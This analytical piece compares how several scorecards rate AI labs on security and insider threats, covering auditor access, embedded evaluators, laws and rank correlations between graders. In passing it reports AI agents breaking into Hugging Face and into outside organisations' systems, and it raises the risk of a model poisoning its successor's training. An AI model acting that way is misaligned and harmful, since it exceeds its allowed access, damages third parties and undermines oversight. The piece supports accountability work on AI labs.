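Labs have good reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of its training, is commercially sensitive. The argument for withholding information is particularly strong for details of how a lab monitors its staff.

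Brundage and colleagues reply that an auditor can examine the details and publish only a summary. The board, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. Auditors could work on the company's premises or use laptops that it monitors. Companies already do something similar in mergers, where a "clean team" sees the other side's secrets but stays out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. For the two-approver rule, the public verdict could give the period and systems covered and the number of exceptions, which would be of very little use to an attacker.

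The public then has to trust the auditor, who also becomes a new kind of insider. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven security risks of giving evaluators access, including theft or manipulation of the model, stolen login details, and access that continues after the work ends. The report, which had Google's support and drew on 39 experts, describes a standoff in which developers restrict access for security reasons and evaluators can't get the information they need.

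The standoff should be easier to resolve for insider controls than for tests of the model itself. An auditor checking an approval rule needs to read logs and settings, but doesn't need a copy of the weights or permission to change anything. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access their task requires and setting an end date for it. A lab should already take both precautions with its employees.

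### What laws and the White House accord require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that these must also cover a company's internal use of its models. The Act addresses insider threats more directly than most scorecards do, because a framework must cover the protection of unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. This requirement covers tampering as well as theft, but it doesn't mention training data or reward rules.

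But the company chooses the measures, and the Act does not require an independent audit of whether they work. The public can read the framework but may never see the approval records. FLI also gave its reviewers summaries of New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, but only as background, so compliance with either law has no fixed effect on a grade.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for measures against insider threats. According to Gomez and colleagues, it also requires each company that signs to assign responsibility for checking how well it manages severe risks, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company can decide who does the checking.

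The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over model providers. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and its access can extend to source code. It could therefore obtain the records behind an approval rule. The public would probably learn far less than the Commission, because the Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with four layers of oversight. Each company promises to set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* includes the accord's wording.

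The first commitment is to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment". It also covers models that hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. None of the four commitments mentions employees who might hack or misuse those systems. A company could include approval rules for training code among its controls, and the auditor would then check whether they were "operating as intended". This standard offers weak protection against a chief executive, who has a large say in what the company intends.

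The commitments also don't promise public results. Auditors report to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could both claim to have passed an independent audit when one had undergone something like AAL-2 and the other a few weeks of model tests.

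### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late for some dangers. An AI system still in internal use could, for example, try to poison its successor's training. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, which outsiders can't examine by questioning a model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to do embedded evaluations, but the same reasoning applies to a human insider who tampers with training.

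Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The six team members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their assessments without approval, but Anthropic can have certain material removed, including customer data and some details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe what kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

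These terms are much better than those for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The results will be public, but they may not cover insider controls. METR can assess Anthropic's safety practices, so it could ask to see approval records for training code, but the announcement doesn't commit it to doing so. Anthropic also wants its evaluators to be experts in the capabilities of frontier models, and such experts may not be the best people to find a flaw in a permission system.

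The team also has only six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people can't audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place in large banks, but Krell notes that banks get whole teams of them. Six people could still check one narrow control thoroughly if they made it a priority.

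METR has the highest of three levels of access at Anthropic. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. A reader who learns that outsiders have "evaluated" Anthropic therefore needs to know which level of access they had.

Evaluators also vary in how independent they are of the labs they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture appears not to meet that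 standard.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" in September and promised that "we will do the same", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of an employee's. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. It also described them as a first phase, so the assessors may get more access later. For now, describing the assessors as "embedded" doesn't establish that they can inspect insider controls.

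### The 2026 security failures as a test of the grades

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed serious security failures in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations. Neither case involved a human insider, so the failures can't show whether an employee could steal a model or tamper with its training, but they are a limited test of what the grades mean.

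SaferAI and FLI both give the two companies their two highest overall scores. FLI stopped gathering evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack in July, so its reviewers could not have considered the attack. Anyone who took a good overall ranking as a sign that a company kept its systems under control would have been misled.

Some of the narrower scores look better justified in hindsight. SaferAI gave Anthropic and OpenAI only 40% each for containment, which covers a model's escape as well as its theft. AI Lab Watch gave Anthropic 3% and OpenAI 2% for preventing AI systems from secretly working against their safety measures. FLI gave both companies a D+ for existential safety, which includes how companies monitor and control models during internal use.

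Those low scores are still weak evidence that the graders had spotted a particular problem, because most other companies scored as low or lower. If graders fail almost every company, they will seem to have predicted any failure that occurs. Two companies are also too few to test a ranking, and both had disclosed what went wrong. A lab that monitored its agents less closely might have had a similar failure without noticing, and its grades would show no sign of it.

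METR documented the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and by October was also investigating Anthropic's failures. METR proposes that such investigations include reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. Graders who work from published documents can do none of this unless a company gives them access.

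## Where the ratings diverge and why

Microsoft has the second-highest containment grade in SaferAI's paper but a security score of 0% on AI Lab Watch. The table lists the scores of seven companies, with the date of the evidence behind each column.

| Company | SaferAI overall | SaferAI containment | FLI overall (out of 4.3) | AI Lab Watch security | White House study, weight security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
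| *Evidence* | *Frameworks of 2025* | *Frameworks of 2025* | *To 3 June 2026* | *To 13 July 2025* | *To 31 December 2024* |
| Anthropic | 34% | 40% | 2.66 | 3% | 67% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 40% | 2.28 | 0% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% | 2.01 | 5% | 33% (as Google) |
| Meta | 21% | 10% | 1.32 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0.65 | 0% | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | 18% | 49% | Not covered | 0% | 67% |
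| Amazon | 18% | 74% | Not covered | Not covered | 33% |

According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the scores in the paper apply to the previous year's policies.

All three security columns are about protecting model weights, mainly from theft, so readers can't use the table to compare companies on tampering, and it is a poor guide to insider threats.

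### The overall rankings nearly agree

SaferAI and FLI both graded five of these companies. Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference between each company's two ranks to measure how closely the rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

| Company | SaferAI rank | FLI rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
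| Meta | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Only Google DeepMind and Meta have swapped places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2. For n companies, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)). With five companies, that is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 0.9.

Five companies are too few to prove much, though. Of the 120 ways to rank them, five match FLI's order at least this well, so a random ranking would have about a 4% chance of doing so. Without xAI, which is last on both lists, the correlation falls to 0.8, and a random ranking would match at least that well one time in six.

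The result also depends on which edition of the Index we use. The Winter 2025 edition ranked xAI fourth and Meta sixth, both with a D. It is closer in time to the frameworks SaferAI read, but its ranking gives a correlation of only 0.7.

The graders also share material, which explains some of their agreement. FLI uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain, and AI Lab Watch's tracking of safety research for Existential Safety. The shared material probably isn't the main reason they agree, because FLI's letter grades in the other four domains rank the five companies in the same order, apart from ties. But the same panel graded every domain, and a reviewer who thinks well of a company in one domain may grade it generously in another.

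AI Lab Watch's overall scores are also similar to SaferAI's. For the six companies they have in common, the correlation is about 0.8, and both rank Anthropic first.

### The security rankings do not

The same calculation gives much lower figures for security. Companies with equal scores share the average of their ranks.

| Security scores compared | Companies in common | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
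| SaferAI containment and White House study | 6 | 0.5 |
| SaferAI containment and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.05 |
| White House study and AI Lab Watch | 5 | −0.1 |

Amazon accounts for most of the disagreement between SaferAI and the White House study. Without Amazon, the correlation between their scores rises to 0.9. The two correlations involving AI Lab Watch depend almost entirely on Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the only companies in the table that it gave any credit for security. These correlations are therefore fragile, but the gaps between individual scores are large: 49% and 0% for Microsoft, 40% and 0% for OpenAI, and 74% and 33% for Amazon.

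### Promises and practice

The ratings may diverge because some graders score what a company promises and others score what it has done. The clearest test of this is in risk identification, an area outside security, where Stelling and colleagues gave xAI and Google DeepMind the same 22%. They singled out xAI's five-step account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon as the industry's leading practice.

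The Future of Life Institute looks at the tests companies have run. In its Risk Assessment domain, it gave Google DeepMind a C+ and xAI a D-. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, including a lack of data on whether its models can do AI research. These findings are compatible, since a company can describe a danger well and still test for it badly.

Security is harder to test in this way because none of the graders has inspected a company's controls. Wang and colleagues come closest because they ask for published evidence that a company has acted. Their study gave Meta zero for limiting access to its weights. SaferAI gave Meta 75% for stating a security target, partly because the company promised to restrict access at its critical level to "a small number of experts".

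Both marks can be right for Meta too. Meta published its framework in February 2025, after the White House study had stopped collecting evidence. Earlier publication would probably not have helped, because the framework's promise concerns a future model, and the study had already given Meta no credit for saying it intended to detect insider threats.

### The height of the bar

Microsoft's scores of 49% from SaferAI and 0% from Stein-Perlman are compatible. SaferAI graded how well the company had described and justified its security measures, while Stein-Perlman asked whether it was preparing to withstand "top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions". A company can describe its measures in detail without planning to stop the world's most capable intelligence agencies.

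SaferAI and AI Lab Watch must also have been looking for different things. A stricter standard lowers every company's score but usually leaves the best ones near the top. Among the six companies that both graders cover, Google DeepMind is fourth in SaferAI's containment ratings but first on AI Lab Watch, while Microsoft is first in those containment ratings but joint last on AI Lab Watch.

SaferAI grades security targets separately from containment, and its marks for those targets suggest what the difference is. The appendix gives equal weight to targets stated in words and in numbers.

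| Company | SaferAI, security target | SaferAI, containment | AI Lab Watch security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 63% | 25% | 5% |
| Meta | 38% | 10% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 30% | 40% | 3% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 49% | 0% |
| xAI | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 5% | 40% | 0% |

AI Lab Watch's scores correlate at 0.7 with the marks for targets, but at only 0.05 with those for containment. Stein-Perlman seems to have rewarded companies for the level of security they aimed for, which makes sense for a test of preparation. This evidence is only suggestive, because four of the six companies tied at zero and Meta doesn't fit the pattern well. Still, it explains how Google DeepMind could come first on AI Lab Watch despite saying so little about its actual measures.

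### What graders do with silence

The graders also treat missing information differently, so a company that publishes nothing about its security could get a zero, a full mark or no mark at all. SaferAI gives 0% when a framework doesn't mention a subject. Wang and colleagues give a zero both when they find nothing and when what they find is too weak, but they award the point by default if they think an indicator doesn't apply to the company. FLI doesn't grade the protection of weights.

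FLI's own reviewers disagreed about how to interpret a lack of evidence when they graded whistleblowing. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers. An absence of complaints could mean that staff are content or that they're afraid to speak.

The White House study gave Google 33% for weight security and OpenAI 67%, because it found evidence for one of three possible points for Google and two for OpenAI. If we treat the missing points as unknown, Google's true score could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, OpenAI's from 67% to 100%, and Meta's from 0% to 100%. These ranges overlap, so the study can't show that OpenAI protects its weights better than Google or Meta, only that it had documented more.

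Even distinguishing a vague statement from silence can be hard. xAI claims "appropriate information security standards" in its framework, but SaferAI gave it 0% for defining its measures. On SaferAI's published scale, 0% means the subject is "not mentioned at all" and 10% is for a bare acknowledgement, so xAI arguably deserved 10%. That would have raised its containment grade from 0% to 6%.

Graders have a good reason to score undisclosed information as zero. If they left it out of the score, a company with weak security would do best by publishing nothing. Stelling and colleagues say they chose criteria that they believe companies should document publicly, so a zero is a fair mark for accountability.

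Companies have good reasons to keep some security details secret, so a zero for staff monitoring might mean either that a company has no monitoring programme or that it has chosen not to disclose one. Recording "no evidence" separately from "evidence of no control" would keep pressure on companies to disclose without implying that the graders know which is true.

### How much security counts

SaferAI gave Amazon both the 74% for containment and the 18% overall, so the gap does not reflect a disagreement between graders. Containment makes up only about 4.4% of the overall score, and Amazon scored lower on other subjects.

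We can test how much this weighting matters by increasing containment's weight and shrinking the others in proportion. At about 9%, roughly double its present weight, Amazon would tie with Meta. At slightly over 10%, Google DeepMind would also pass Meta, and SaferAI's ranking of the five companies that both it and FLI grade would match FLI's. Amazon would need a weight of about 35% to overtake Anthropic. These figures are approximate because they use rounded scores.

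Security also makes up a small share of the other graders' overall scores. It counts for 12% of AI Lab Watch's score and 10% of the White House study's, and FLI doesn't grade it separately. The overall rankings can therefore be very similar even when the graders disagree widely about a company's security.

### The age of the evidence

The age of the evidence matters less than you might expect for the top companies. SaferAI's 34% for Anthropic is based on a policy from May 2025, while FLI's 2.66 covers evidence up to June 2026. Between those dates Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, but it ranks first on both lists.

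The lower places in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) ranking changed in the six months between its Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. FLI said Meta had carried out more internal and external evaluations. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to produce child sexual abuse material.

FLI also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and xAI may have dropped partly because these gave the panel more grounds to mark it down. To isolate the effect of time, a grader would have to apply the old indicators to the new evidence.

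The age of the evidence doesn't explain the differences in security scores well. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 67% in the White House study and 0% on AI Lab Watch, which used evidence about six months newer, but there is no sign that either company dismantled its security in the meantime.

### Why SaferAI places Meta above Google DeepMind

SaferAI has explained the one swap in the overall rankings. Stelling and colleagues say Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on risk modelling (working out step by step how a danger could lead to harm). They also say Meta commits to more detailed monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind relies more on discretionary wording. Other graders take account of research output and model cards, which SaferAI leaves out. Stelling and colleagues think the ratings "complement rather than contradict each other".

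The component scores support the point about risk modelling, where Meta has 41% and Google DeepMind 13%. That difference alone would put Meta about 2.8 points ahead overall, but Google DeepMind recovers 2.5 of those points by covering known risks more fully. Meta also leads by 75% to 18% in monitoring for new risks after release, but this adds only about 0.7 points because the criterion has so little weight.

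| SaferAI heading | Meta | Google DeepMind | Effect on Meta's overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% | +0.25 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% | +1.5 |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% | −1.75 |
| Risk governance | 15% | 11% | +1.0 |
| Overall | 21% | 20% | +1.0 |

Google DeepMind is ahead on risk treatment, the heading that includes containment. Meta's lead of one point could easily have gone the other way.

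SaferAI's example of discretionary wording is Google DeepMind's statement that its measures "may be updated if deemed necessary". This is a little awkward, because elsewhere the paper quotes the same statement as the most explicit reference by any company to monitoring whether safeguards still work. The paper gives it 75% there, but the appendix gives it 50%, level with Meta. The statement is specific about monitoring but weak as a promise, so a reader could reasonably emphasise either.

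FLI's Safety Frameworks domain is the closest we have to a second opinion on SaferAI's ratings. The panel used SaferAI's criteria, drew on its evidence and did not count research output, but still graded Google DeepMind (C) above Meta (C-). If FLI's wider range of evidence were the only reason the two scorecards rank these companies in opposite order, Meta should have scored higher in this domain.

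The panel's comments suggest that it largely accepted SaferAI's description of the two companies. It praised Meta for "strong threat modeling" and Google DeepMind for matching RAND's security levels to its models' capabilities. It also thought Meta's approach to chemical and biological risks was inadequate, and seems to have given that weakness more weight than the modeling. However, it reviewed the frameworks as of June 2026, which may differ from the versions SaferAI scored. The difference between a C and a C- may also be only a few hundredths of a grade point.

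### Which differences are about facts

Most of the gaps in the main table could exist even if every grader had the facts right. For example, Microsoft can have well-described measures but no plan against the strongest states, and Meta can have a clear target for a future model but no published evidence of access limits in 2024. Whether Meta ranks above or below Google DeepMind depends mostly on which parts of a framework the grader thinks are important.

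The graders come closest to a factual dispute over Amazon. SaferAI's reviewers quoted a rule that engineers must belong to the right permission group to access model data, while the White House study gave Amazon no point for limiting access to its weights. These marks don't strictly conflict, because the graders used different documents and asked for different proof. But both concern who could open the files containing the weights of Nova, Amazon's flagship model, and neither grader knows the answer.

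Some differences come from graders' judgment rather than from the facts or the questions. In the White House study, the two authors who did the scoring followed the same method but disagreed on about a quarter of the indicators before discussing them. If that rate applied to the three indicators on weights, two such graders would agree on all three about 43% of the time. Each disagreement moves a company's score by 33 points, which equals the gap between Google and OpenAI.

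An experiment could separate these causes. An auditor would assemble one file on one company, showing who can copy its weights, what it has promised and which attackers it is preparing for. The file would have a fixed date and mark each claim as confirmed, disproved or unchecked. Two graders would score it independently, each using their own criteria and then the other's.

| Result | Most likely source of the original gap |
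|---|---|
| The scores converge as soon as both graders use the file | Missing or mistaken facts |
| The scores converge only when both use the same criteria | Different questions |
| The scores differ even with the same file and criteria | Judgement |

The graders would have to commit to their criteria before opening the file, or they might adjust them to fit what they found. Several pairs of graders would be better than one pair, which might agree by luck.

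The gap between Microsoft's ratings would probably remain after the audit and close only if the graders exchanged criteria. A permission list can confirm that the company's controls work as described, but Microsoft would still lack a plan to resist a major intelligence agency. The audit would matter more for Amazon. If Nova's permission list were short and matched people's jobs, Amazon would earn the White House study's point for limited access. Its score there would rise from 33% to 67%, close to its 74% from SaferAI.
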